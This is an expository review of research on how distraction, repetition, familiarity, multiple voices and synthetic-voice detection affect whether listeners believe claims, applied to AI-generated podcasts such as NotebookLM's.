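Repeating a claim seems to affect belief about as much when people hear it as when they read it. Ye and colleagues' pooled effect is 0.30 for spoken statements and 0.38 for written ones, with no reliable difference. The plausible range for spoken statements is wide, from 0.12 to 0.48. Another 25 results come from experiments that presented statements one way at first and another way at the test. Ye and colleagues did not assign these results a modality, so there is no separate estimate for a person who hears a claim on a podcast and later reads it in a post.

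The results for spoken claims leave open what happens when the listener is busy. The only study Ye and colleagues cite on divided attention is by Ly and colleagues, who used only written claims. Each claim stayed on the screen for three seconds before the second task began, to make sure people read the whole sentence. Most people can read a line of trivia in that time, so the vowel question interrupted whatever thinking came after the reading, and then had them look back at a word in the same sentence.

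People listening to a radio in the next room may not hear every claim in full. If a listener turns on a tap, the narrator keeps talking, and she may miss several claims before she turns it off. Ly and colleagues suggest a more demanding test than vowel counting, in which people read claims while trying to remember unrelated words that they hear. This would resemble scrolling through the news with a podcast on, except that the claims would be in the text and the distraction in the audio.

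None of these experiments played continuous speech in the background while people did something else and then had them rate how true its claims seemed. Richardson and colleagues' experiment with the Alexa voice was more like listening in a kitchen, but it measured people's spelling, not their beliefs.

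## Whether distracted listeners argue back less

Podcast hosts argue for opinions as well as state facts, and most listeners hear an argument only once. Distraction tends to make weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, because it interrupts the thoughts a listener would have had in reply. The main evidence comes from experiments in the 1960s and 1970s in which students heard a recorded speech while watching or doing something else. Listening to a podcast in the kitchen is more like this than like reading trivia while counting vowels.

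### A speech against fraternities

In 1964, the psychologists Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played a recorded speech attacking fraternities to members of American college fraternities. Some of the men watched a film of the speaker, while others heard the same speech over an unrelated funny short film about a painter. The men who watched the painter tended to be more persuaded, and they thought better of the speaker.

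Festinger and Maccoby proposed that someone who hears an attack on something he values silently argues back, and that the painter film left the men less able to do so. The results for students outside the fraternities fit this explanation. These students had little reason to defend fraternities, and which film they watched made no clear difference.

Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. In 1968, Haaland and Venkatesan found that distraction made a message less persuasive. The painter film might also have worked simply because it was funny and put the men in a good mood.

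### Strong arguments and weak ones

To reconcile these findings, Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock proposed in 1976 that distraction interrupts whatever a listener would have thought about a message, favourable or unfavourable. It would therefore mostly interrupt objections when the arguments are weak and agreement when they are strong.

To test this, they had students listen to a message about tuition fees that contained either strong or weak arguments. While listening, the students had to record where an X flashed on a screen. The X never appeared for some students and appeared as often as every three seconds for others.

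Macmillan's textbook chart *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion* shows how students responded to a message in favour of cutting tuition. Students with little distraction agreed with the cut if they heard strong arguments and disagreed if they heard weak ones, even though most students would presumably welcome lower fees. Among highly distracted students, the strength of the arguments did not affect whether they agreed.

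The design also tested a rival explanation from Festinger's own theory of cognitive dissonance. People may value what they have worked for, so a student who struggled to follow the message might agree with it to justify the effort. If so, distraction should have made the strong arguments more persuasive too, but it made them less persuasive.

A simplified formula shows why the two effects run in opposite directions. Let $F$ be the number of favourable thoughts a message would provoke in an attentive listener, $C$ the number of objections, and $q$ the share of this thinking that survives distraction. Let $k$ be the influence of everything else, such as a pleasant voice. Then

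$$\text{change in opinion} = q\,(F - C) + k$$

Suppose a podcast host argues that a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. A strong argument provokes four favourable thoughts and one objection, a weak argument provokes one favourable thought and four objections, and $k$ is zero. An attentive listener moves three points towards the host's view after the strong argument and three points away after the weak one. If a chore reduces her thinking to a third, she moves only one point in the same direction each time, so the distraction makes the strong argument two points less persuasive and the weak one two points more persuasive.

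Watching for an X, like chopping onions, occupies the eyes and leaves the ears free. But the students probably heard more of the message than someone cooking would, because they were in a laboratory with nothing else to listen to.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and another psychologist, John Cacioppo, later developed the elaboration likelihood model, one of the best-known theories of persuasion. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message and connecting them with what one already knows. When people elaborate a lot, the quality of the arguments largely determines how far they change their minds. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. On the peripheral route, people think little about the arguments and may rely on surface cues, such as how expert or likeable the speaker seems. Most real cases fall somewhere between the two.

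People need both the motivation and the ability to elaborate. A driver with strong feelings about congestion charges may lack the ability while merging onto a motorway. Someone listening in bed can think about the arguments for a few minutes but may not care enough to do so. The model predicts that both will give more weight to cues than an attentive, interested listener would.

Chaiken's 1980 experiments support the idea that motivation affects what persuades people. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded when a message contained more arguments, while students who didn't expect to discuss it were more persuaded when the speaker was likeable.

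Critics of the model often object to how it defines a strong argument. Researchers usually test arguments on other students and label an argument strong if it provokes mostly favourable thoughts. The label therefore describes how people respond to an argument, not whether it is sound. An invented statistic about how much traffic fell in another city could easily count as strong, because few listeners would know enough to object.

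### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Distraction looks more dangerous if Daniel Gilbert is right that people believe a claim first and can reject it only afterwards. He took this idea from the philosopher Spinoza, whereas Descartes thought that people understand a claim before they accept or reject it. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people should leave them believing false claims but shouldn't make them doubt true ones.

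Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this prediction. In one experiment, people read definitions of supposed Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes a tone sounded just after the signal, and they had to press a button. These interruptions made people more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false.

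In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Malone and Romin Tafarodi then tested whether the same thing happens when a decision depends on the claims. Marsh and Yang (2017) describe the paper's best-known experiment, in which participants played the judge in two robbery cases. They knew that the true statements in each crime report were in black and the false ones in red. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report and milder in the other. Half the participants did a second task while reading.

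According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay about this research, the second task made a large difference to the prison sentences people recommended for the robber. Participants with no second task recommended about seven years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and about six when they made it sound milder. Distracted participants recommended about eleven years in the first case and about six in the second.

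This study differs from listening to a podcast because participants knew from the colour code which statements were false. Distraction stopped them from making full use of that knowledge. Podcasts don't mark false statements, so even an undistracted listener has to find the errors herself.

#### Replies to Gilbert

Uri Hasson and two colleagues argued in 2005 that Gilbert's result depended on the kind of statement he used. People learn almost nothing from being told that a Hopi word does not mean "star", so they have little to remember, but if they're told that a man does not own a television, they can infer something about how he lives. When knowing that a statement was false was informative in this way, interruption didn't damage people's memory that it was false. Hasson's team concluded that people can understand a claim without believing it.

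In 2009, Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann raised another objection, that much of Gilbert's evidence came from made-up facts, including some about an imaginary animal called a "glark", so participants had no knowledge to help them reject anything. Richter's team used claims about familiar things and found that people with firm relevant knowledge rejected false ones efficiently, even while doing a second task. In another of their experiments, people judged the spelling of words as they appeared in sentences. They were slower to answer "yes" when the sentence was false, although its truth had nothing to do with spelling, which suggests that people do some checking automatically.

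Later experiments also cast doubt on Gilbert's theory. Nadarevic and Erdfelder reported in 2013 that people who knew in advance how reliable each source was remembered that a statement was false as well as they remembered that one was true. If only false statements needed an extra mental label, memory for the two should have differed. In 2022, Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment with both plausible and implausible definitions. Interrupted people tended to treat the plausible ones as true, as Gilbert had found, but the implausible ones as false.

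The strong version of Gilbert's claim, that nobody can understand a statement without first believing it, now looks doubtful. Mayo's 2019 review, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, argues that people also reject information spontaneously. A weaker version, that distracted people tend to accept a new claim if it sounds plausible and nothing they know readily contradicts it, fits the evidence better. They might do so simply because most of what people tell them is true, without any special mental process.

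The false claim about the Tour de France is plausible, so a distracted cook might well accept it. Richter and colleagues found that people quickly checked a claim when they knew something that directly contradicted it. It is less clear that they would catch this error, which takes an inference to spot.

### Listening compared with reading

People may scrutinise spoken claims less than written ones even when they are paying attention. In *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, Geipel and Keysar (2022) gave people questions with a tempting wrong answer, either in writing or as recordings. One was "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

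They also used control questions that had no tempting wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | People | Trick questions: read / heard | Control questions: read / heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting errors in trivia questions | 89 | 53 / 43 | 81 / 80 |
| Riddles | 353 | 35 / 25 | 88 / 87 |
| Riddles, with the text shown one phrase at a time | 239 | 47 / 37 | 88 / 87 |
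| Judging whether an argument is logically valid | 149 | 60 / 54 | none |

Another experiment in Beijing found the same pattern with 389 Mandarin speakers. Those who read the riddles scored 15 percentage points lower on trick riddles than on control riddles, while those who heard them scored 26 points lower.

The equal scores on control questions suggest that listeners heard and understood the words. They were just less likely to notice that something was wrong.

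Geipel and Keysar showed some people the riddles one phrase at a time so that they couldn't look back. These readers got 47% right, compared with 54% for people who saw the whole text and 37% for listeners, so more than half of the gap between reading and listening remained. But the phrase-by-phrase readers could still pause before clicking to the next one, whereas the recordings played at a fixed speed. In the logic task, both readers and listeners clicked from one statement to the next, so the timing was better matched. The gap there was only six points, barely larger than chance could explain.

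Geipel and Keysar also point out that in the trivia experiment, people who read the first block of questions did just as well on a second block that they heard. They take this as a sign that reading puts people in an analytic frame of mind that carries over to listening. Practice is a simpler explanation. If people get better at spotting trick questions as they go, they will do better on the second block for that reason alone, which could hide the disadvantage of listening.

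Whether people listen or read probably doesn't affect every kind of thinking. Rodriguez-Cruz (2023), in *Language Modality and Decision Making*, a master's thesis from Keysar's group, found no effect on a decision task. But *Language modality influences risk perception* (2023) reports that people judged innovations more favourably when they heard about them than when they read about them. Stiff, in a textbook on persuasion, describes a 2008 study by Braverman in which factual messages were more persuasive in writing and personal testimonials were more persuasive as audio. An AI-made podcast in which a synthetic host tells a "personal" story might be less persuasive as a transcript.

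In comments quoted in AudioAZ's *Is reading always better for your brain than listening to audiobooks?*, Geipel says that focused listening is as effective as reading but that people who multitask may process what they hear less deeply. The expectation about multitasking is reasonable, but Geipel and Keysar did not test this, since none of their listeners had another task to do. However, their experiments with riddles found a disadvantage even for these listeners.

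### Sound quality as a cue

A listener who isn't weighing the arguments may be influenced by how easy the speaker is to hear. *Good Sound, Good Research* (Newman and Schwarz, 2018) tested this by giving people identical recordings of scientists in good or poor sound. In one experiment, according to USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018), 97 people watched two short conference talks, one with clear sound and one with degraded sound. They thought the speaker with poor sound was less intelligent and less likeable, and the research less important. Another 99 people gave similar answers about interviews from a public radio programme.

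These people rated the researcher and the research, which isn't the same as believing a particular statement. A poor recording can also make words hard to understand, and someone who misses half a talk has good reason to think less of it.

Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, tried to rule this out by making recordings sound tinny while keeping the words easy to understand. Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* reports that more than 5,100 people took part, each hearing a speaker who was applying for a job, looking for a partner or describing a car accident. Tinny voices got lower ratings for hireability, romantic appeal, credibility and intelligence, whether they were human or computer-generated.

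The effects were moderate or small. *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) reports that, for the job application, clear sound raised hireability by 0.35 standard deviations for a human voice and 0.43 for a synthetic one. Barnstone repeated this part of the research with 248 people and found no reliable effect. The clear recordings averaged 68 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the tinny ones averaged 67.

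This replication alone doesn't settle much, because it was far smaller than the original experiments and its margin of error runs from a slight advantage for tinny sound to an effect nearly as large as the original. Weighting the two original results and Barnstone's by sample size gives an average a little under 0.4. A larger replication that also found nothing would be more worrying.

Knowing about the effect may not remove it. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, people rated candidates as less hireable when the sound and picture were poor, even after an explicit warning that quality could bias them. But ease of processing doesn't always help a speaker. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that ease makes people like something more if it supports what they want to believe, and less if it supports something they don't want to believe. A driver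 who hates congestion charges might therefore react badly to a very clear case for one.

### A synthetic host with uneven arguments

Nobody seems to have tested how an AI-made podcast with good and bad arguments affects someone who is half listening, but the older experiments allow some predictions. Suppose the podcast about congestion charges has one strong argument and two weak ones, with the same numbers of favourable thoughts and objections as before. Suppose also that a clear, confident voice adds one point to the listener's opinion, and that driving cuts her thinking by two thirds.

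| Arguments in the podcast | Attentive listener | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|
| One strong, two weak | −2 | 0 |
| Two strong, one weak | +4 | +2 |

With these invented numbers, the weaker podcast turns an attentive listener against the charge but leaves the driver's opinion unchanged. The stronger podcast persuades both, though it persuades the driver less. Distraction therefore reduces both how much bad arguments backfire and how much good ones persuade. Anyone who publishes thousands of unchecked scripts for background listening loses less by leaving the bad arguments in than they would if listeners were paying attention.

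The voice accounts for half of the stronger podcast's effect on the driver and only a quarter of its effect on the attentive listener. But a synthetic voice can be a disadvantage. Barnstone's participants rated human voices about 15 points higher than synthetic ones on the 100-point scale, a much larger difference than between clear and tinny sound. Those synthetic recordings used an older Amazon voice, and newer ones may do better. Most professional podcasts also have clean sound, so an AI-made show's clean sound would be an advantage mainly over amateur recordings and phone-in guests.

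A podcast full of convincing false statistics would behave like the stronger argument in the table, because most attentive listeners would have no objection to make. Driving would therefore protect a listener a little from those statistics, but it leaves her more exposed to bad arguments that she would have seen through with her full attention.

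## How familiarity breeds liking and a false sense of agreement

Someone who listens to the same narrator every night may come to like the voice, and if they keep hearing the same opinion, they may come to think that most people hold it. Repetition alone can produce both effects. Experiments have found that people come to like even advertisements they don't remember seeing. There is much less evidence that either effect makes people believe a particular claim.

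### Liking what is familiar

In February 1967, the Associated Press reported that a student at Oregon State University had been attending class for two months inside a big black bag, with only his bare feet showing. His classmates were hostile at first, then curious and finally friendly. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) used the story to introduce the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it. "Mere" means that the person only has to be able to perceive the thing.

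Zajonc showed 72 people made-up seven-letter words up to 25 times each. He then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. The more often people had seen a word, the better they thought its meaning was. All 12 words got higher ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less, which would happen by luck only one time in 4,096.

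These people had also said the words aloud, so they might have preferred the ones that were easier to pronounce. Zajonc repeated the experiment with imitation Chinese characters, which people only looked at, and got the same result for all but one character. Both experiments asked people to guess whether a word or character meant something good, which is not quite the same as asking whether they liked it.

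Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so ten more exposures add about 240 times as much after the first as after the thousandth. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which their participants had already seen thousands of times. If voices follow the same curve, ten episodes would increase people's liking for a new synthetic presenter far more than for a newsreader they have heard for years.

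### Whether people tire of it

In 1989, Robert Bornstein pooled the first twenty years of experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to roughly half a standard deviation. The effect was substantially larger for things people perceived without being aware of them. In a later direct test, exposure increased liking more for shapes and photographs shown for five thousandths of a second than for those shown for half a second.

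In 2017, Montoya and colleagues pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with exposure and then falls. If $n$ is the number of exposures, the curve has the form

$$\text{liking} = a + bn - cn^2$$

with $b$ and $c$ both positive, so liking peaks at $n = b/2c$. Boredom is the usual explanation for the fall.

The curve appeared for images but not for sounds, so it might describe how people respond to a podcast's logo but is a poor guide to how they respond to the narrator's voice. People may still tire of a voice, but the pooled experiments don't show when.

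Other results also make it hard to predict how much people will come to like a presenter. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that found no mere exposure effect for faces. The researchers suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone from a face alone. Listeners might be equally reluctant to judge a voice. In *Motormouth*, humming during exposure removed the effect for sequences of tones but not for words. Someone who hums while cooking with a show on might therefore come to like the show's name more, but not its jingle.

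### Advertisements people don't look at

Advertising researchers have studied exposure without attention because people ignore most advertisements. *The Influence of Print Advertisement Organization on Affect toward a Brand Name* (Janiszewski, 1990) reports three experiments in which people's opinion of a brand name depended on where it appeared relative to the part of the advertisement they were attending to. Janiszewski argued that when one half of the brain is busy with the main material, the other half processes the remaining material more. In 1993 he reported that seeing a brand name or package could improve people's attitude to the brand even if they couldn't recall seeing it. Topolinski, Lindner and Freudenberg (2014) cite this among several studies in which exposure to brands had similar benefits.

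Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, tested web banner ads. Students read a five-page article about online education, expecting questions on it, while banners changed every five seconds at the top of the screen. One banner, for the unfamiliar camera brand Pretec, appeared 0, 5 or 20 times. Afterwards, students who had been shown it did no better than chance at picking it out from a pair.

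The students nevertheless liked it more after repeated showings. On a nine-point scale, their positive reactions averaged 3.91 if the banner had never appeared, 4.73 after five showings and 5.11 after twenty. The increase from zero to five showings was about 0.4 standard deviations. Negative reactions didn't change, which suggests that repetition added a mild pleasant feeling rather than making all reactions stronger.

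A second experiment tested whether 304 students could correct for this feeling. Soft meditation music played throughout, and some students received an instruction about it before rating the banner.

| What students heard about the music | Banner never shown | Banner shown five times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75 | 5.92 |
| It might influence their judgement | 4.76 | 5.77 |
| It might make things easier to take in | 4.81 | 4.72 |
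| It might affect their feelings | 4.83 | 4.74 |

The general warning made little difference. The effect disappeared only when students had a specific reason to distrust their feelings or how easily things came to mind. When students mistakenly blamed the music for the feeling that repetition had produced, they discounted that feeling.

These results may not apply directly to a radio in the next room. A banner that someone isn't looking at is still in view, and a brand name can be recognised at a glance, whereas a listener has to follow speech as it goes by. Someone who has chosen a podcast also knows that she has heard the host before. In *Memory enhances the Mere Exposure Effect*, Stafford and Grimes use experiments with brand logos to dispute the common view that recognition weakens the effect. If that view were right, hosts would gain less than unnoticed banners do.

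### Why liking is different from believing

The mere exposure effect works on things that can't be true or false, whereas the illusory truth effect requires a statement. The Pretec banner showed a name, some cameras and a "click here" button but made no claim, and Zajonc's characters had no meaning.

Both effects probably depend on processing fluency, which is how easily people take something in, but people may interpret that ease differently depending on what they are judging. Fang and colleagues point out that a pleasant feeling is useful evidence about whether you like something, but not about whether it is true. They expect people to use the feeling when judging liking and to rely on other cues when judging truth.

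The cook could therefore grow fond of her narrator and still reject what he says about the Tour de France. She could also dislike his voice, switch him off after ten minutes, and still find the claim familiar three weeks later. A company that measures how much people like its synthetic presenters therefore learns little about what those people believe.

### One person who sounds like a crowd

Repeating an opinion can change people's idea of who else holds it. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave people comments supposedly taken from a discussion group. Each participant read either one comment, three comments from the same person, or three comments from three different people. The topics included whether New Jersey should preserve open land and whether the music company Napster should hire a chief executive from outside.

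| What people estimated | One comment | Three comments, one person | Three comments, three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion group's support for open land (1–7) | 4.66 | 5.43 | 6.22 |
| New Jersey homeowners in favour | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Discussion group's support for an outside hire (1–7) | 4.15 | 6.05 | 5.60 |

Most participants correctly remembered how many people had commented, and the results held when Weaver and colleagues analysed only those participants. In another experiment, printing the same email three times on a page raised readers' estimates of support for its view within a political party from 38% to 44%. The repetition looked like a software fault, so readers had no reason to take it as a sign of wider support.

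Weaver and colleagues say that one repetitive person had on average 90% of the influence of three people. That figure seems to compare raw ratings, which are already fairly high after a single comment. Measured as the gain over a single comment, the repetitive person's influence was 50% to 60% of three people's on the New Jersey questions. It was greater than three people's on the Napster question in the table, but that experiment had only 60 participants.

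Prior knowledge gives some protection. Repetition raised students' estimates of support for a more moderate position on abortion from 43% to 63% when the email came from a member of an invented Belgian party. It had no effect when the supposed author was an American Republican, presumably because the students already knew roughly what Republicans thought.

Knowing what a group actually thinks may protect people only briefly from mistaking repetition for agreement. Students at Princeton knew that their classmates generally opposed adding law or business schools. Reading the same student argue for such schools three times didn't change their estimates of student support if they gave them immediately. If they first spent five minutes on an unrelated article, the repetition raised estimated support from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale. Weaver and colleagues think the opinion still felt familiar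 after the delay, but the reason was less obvious to the students. Podcast listeners usually go much longer than five minutes before the subject comes up again.

### Many voices reading one script

When one person repeats an opinion, listeners can hear that it is the same person. With synthetic voices, a publisher can have thirty different presenters read the same script at almost no extra cost. In the New Jersey experiment, estimated support rose by nine percentage points when one person made three comments instead of one, and by another six when the three comments came from three people. Using different synthetic voices could produce that second increase without involving more people.

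In *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, Lee and Nass (2004) had forty people listen to five positive reviews of a book, read either by five synthetic voices or by one. Those who heard five voices rated the book more highly and expected the public to like it more. Computer voices of the time sounded plainly artificial, so people probably didn't imagine five human reviewers, but they still responded as though five voices were better evidence than one.

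This is close to the test we want, but the sample was small and the five reviews were all different. Thirty presenters reading identical words might sound suspicious unless the publisher reworded the script for each, but few people would hear more than one presenter anyway.

More recent experiments with chatbots also suggest that the number of speakers matters. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed topics with one, three or five AI agents and felt more pressure to go along with several agents than with one, particularly when the agents disagreed with them. When the agents agreed with them, a similar share of people found the arguments convincing with one agent (18 of 31) and with five (15 of 30). The pressure to fit in may be weaker for podcast listeners, who aren't taking part in the conversation.

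### Hosts who sound like friends

Regular listeners can feel that they know a host who has never heard of them. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this in 1956, and researchers now call it a parasocial relationship. It involves more than familiarity because the listener also learns about the host's life, opinions and sense of humour.

A devoted listener may trust a host because she feels close to him, but she may also have kept listening because she trusted him from the start. A survey that finds attached listeners more trusting can't show which came first. An experiment could assign people to follow an unfamiliar host for several weeks, then have some of them hear a false claim from that host and others hear the same claim from a stranger.

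In *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2026) analyses how Google's NotebookLM imitates this kind of closeness. Its two hosts constantly interrupt each other with "right", "yeah" and "exactly". They often say "I", express mild uncertainty, and usually finish by asking what the listener thinks. Rettberg calls this "synthetic intimacy", because the hosts use the speech habits of human podcasters without having a place, a past or a community to speak from. Among the podcasts she analysed, she found only one in which a host claimed a personal experience, saying it had been so absorbed in its phone that it walked past a friend.

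To test how much the hosts' manner depends on the subject, Rettberg uploaded a blank page and generated twenty podcasts from it. Most sounded convincing. In one, a host read out an apparent instruction to include a memorable detail or quotation. In another, the software invented a mysterious quotation about a hidden "conduit", and the host who read it added, "Chills, right?" The hosts' excitement was evidently part of the format, even when they had nothing to discuss.

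The friendly manner can also make an error sound like something two people agree on. After Rettberg uploaded papers from a faculty meeting at her Norwegian university, one host said that student fees made up a large share of the university's income, the other concluded that it relied heavily on tuition, and the first confirmed this. Norwegian public universities get most of their money from the government and charge European students no tuition. A listener would have heard two voices endorse the mistake within a few seconds, although a single system had produced both.

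Rettberg studied the podcasts, not their audience, so we don't yet know whether the chatter makes listeners feel closer to the hosts or trust them more. The human-sounding warmth might also irritate people who know an AI produced it. But NotebookLM used the same two voices in every podcast she generated, so a regular user can become familiar with them even when the subjects vary.

### From liking and agreement to belief

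Perceived agreement could influence belief because people often treat a popular opinion as a sensible one. But Weaver and colleagues asked participants only about other people's opinions, not their own. They discuss a 1981 study by Harkins and Petty in which students who read three arguments for compulsory exams from one fellow student were no more persuaded than students who read one argument. Those students probably knew that their classmates opposed the exams, so the extra arguments may not have changed their idea of what others thought.

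Seeing someone else change their mind may have more influence. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people took part in a conversation where one AI agent tried to persuade both them and a second agent. They changed their attitudes more if the second agent accepted the argument than if it held out. While the second agent was still unconvinced, people were less receptive than those in a control condition. A podcast script could use the same device by having one host gradually win over a sceptical co-host.

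People can also go along with a group without being convinced. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of people and AI agents that had to agree on a description. People resisted wording they thought came from an AI but tended to adopt wording close to the group's norm. The study concludes that agreement led by AI agents may come more from conformity than from persuasion. Similarly, someone who repeats a popular phrase from several podcasts may not believe what it implies.

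Repeated exposure could make a voice more likeable, and that liking could make a false factual claim more believable. Chaiken's experiments give some support to the second step, since a likeable speaker swayed the less involved students. But those students were judging a position rather than a factual claim, and they liked the speaker because of how the researchers described or presented him, not because they had heard him many times.

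Even if both steps work, the combined effect could be small. Suppose that repeated exposure raises liking for a presenter by 0.4 standard deviations, as five showings did for the Pretec banner. Suppose also that each standard deviation of liking makes the presenter's claims seem 0.3 standard deviations truer, which is an invented figure. The combined effect is

$$0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$$

standard deviations. That is about a third of the 0.37 that Ye and colleagues found for repeating a claim just once. The extra liking would, however, apply to every claim the presenter made, including claims the listener had never heard before.

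## Whether people notice and remember that the source was a machine

Two-thirds of weekly podcast listeners in the US dislike the idea of an AI version of their favourite host, so knowing that a programme is synthetic might make people slower to believe it. When a colleague repeats the programme's claim to the cook at lunch three weeks later, this protects her only if she noticed that the narrator was synthetic, trusted the programme less for that reason, and still connects her doubt with the claim. In experiments, people often fail to tell good voice clones from human voices, and telling readers that AI wrote a message makes it only slightly less persuasive.

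### Telling synthetic voices from human ones

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested two kinds of voice made with ElevenLabs software. For a generic voice, the user picks an age, gender and accent, and the software generates a new voice to match. Producers use these voices to narrate podcasts and online videos. A clone imitates a real person, in this case from about four minutes of recordings.

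In one study, two groups of 50 people listened to 80 voices, each reading one sentence, and judged whether each voice was human or AI. Both groups heard the same 40 human voices. The other 40 were generic AI voices for the first group and AI clones of real people's voices for the second. The first group was right about 70% of the time and the second about 52%, barely better than guessing.

Clones also made people doubt real speakers. Both experiments used the same human recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them to be human when the other voices were generic and only 62% when the other voices were clones. As convincing synthetic voices become common, people may start to suspect human podcasters too.

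*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) also used ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of 220 Americans. Three hundred listeners judged whether single clips were real or cloned, and did somewhat better than Lavan's listeners. Another 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that any of the voices were synthetic. They took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time, though they seldom confused two different people with similar voices. Subscribers to Sanderson Jones's hijacked podcast would have had the same difficulty telling a clone from the original.

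In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played Lavan's voice clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. The listeners scored 54%, and their confidence barely predicted whether they were right.

| Voices tested | Listeners | Synthetic voices identified | Human voices identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
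| Generic (Lavan and colleagues) | 50 | 59% | 81% | 70% |
| Clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 50 | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 300 | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Clones (Ivory and colleagues) | 172 | 51% | 56% | 54% |

Editing may explain why Barrington's listeners did better with clones. Lavan's team removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every recording, including the human ones, whereas Barrington's clips included unscripted speech. Barrington's listeners were more accurate with unscripted speech and with longer clips. A two-hour history video gives a listener far more speech to judge than one sentence does, but it is also entirely scripted.

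Listeners in these experiments knew that some voices were synthetic, and usually half of them were. Mai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Warning* that neither condition holds in ordinary listening. Suppose a listener hears 1,000 voices, of which 50 are synthetic, and judges them as accurately as Barrington's listeners did. She would correctly suspect about 30 of the synthetic voices and wrongly suspect about 310 human ones, so more than 90% of her suspicions would be wrong. If she learns from experience, she will probably stop acting on her suspicions.

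### Results with other voice systems

Several 2026 studies tested other voice systems, but with few listeners. In Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues' *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people classified 16 recordings of scam calls, half of them made with Play.ht, and were right only 37.5% of the time. Most participants judged six of the eight synthetic clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI. The researchers had written "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both. The two human speakers may have sounded false because they were acting out these scripted hesitations, so the result doesn't show that people generally do worse than chance.

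Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial. The synthetic speech came from ElevenLabs and five open-source systems. Participants scored below chance on clips that were synthetic throughout, partly because of the scoring method. The researchers divided each clip into windows of a fifth of a second and checked whether each one was marked. Someone who correctly flagged a fully synthetic clip, but only once, would have failed on nearly every window.

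The same participants rated how mechanical and how expressive each voice sounded, and these ratings differed between human and synthetic clips even where people had failed to mark anything. A listener can apparently hear that a voice is a little flat without concluding that a machine produced it. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 30 Mandarin speakers. After they had listened to voices labelled "human" or "AI" for about 12 minutes, their brain activity differed more clearly between the two, but they were hardly any better at telling them apart.

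The remaining clues are easy to overlook. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), three listeners compared real recordings with copies made by a newer system, Qwen3-TTS. They noticed that real speakers change pace within a sentence while the copies usually keep a steady rate, and that only the real recordings had background sounds such as other people talking. Few people would be suspicious of a bedtime narrator who read at a steady pace with no background noise.

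Most of the larger experiments used voices from 2024, when generic voices were much easier to spot than clones. That difference would have helped people identify many AI-narrated history videos. If generic voices have since become as convincing as clones, people no longer have that advantage.

### Listening for fakes while doing something else

In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second task makes synthetic voices harder to detect. They cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders with TorToise, an open-source system. Thirty people listened to the real newsreaders, then judged whether clips of 11 to 15 seconds were real or synthetic. For half of the clips, they also watched digits change on a screen and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

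Accuracy was 68% without the digit task and 66% with it. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the study could have missed a real drop of about seven percentage points. The digit task was also easy. Only 11 of the 30 people found the voices easier to judge without it, and six found them harder to judge without it.

In a further test, the same people saw news footage while they listened, and their accuracy rose to 75%. The footage never showed the newsreader, so it gave no direct clue. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that having something to look at may help people concentrate on the sound. Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone did the video test last.

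These results suggest that a light chore doesn't stop people from recognising a synthetic voice when they are trying to, but someone who is cooking usually isn't trying. Ivory and colleagues cite the theory that people assume things are authentic until something makes them suspicious, and they warn that detection may be much lower outside the laboratory. A better test would be to play a synthetic programme to people doing housework, without giving them any hint beforehand, and then ask them to describe the presenter.

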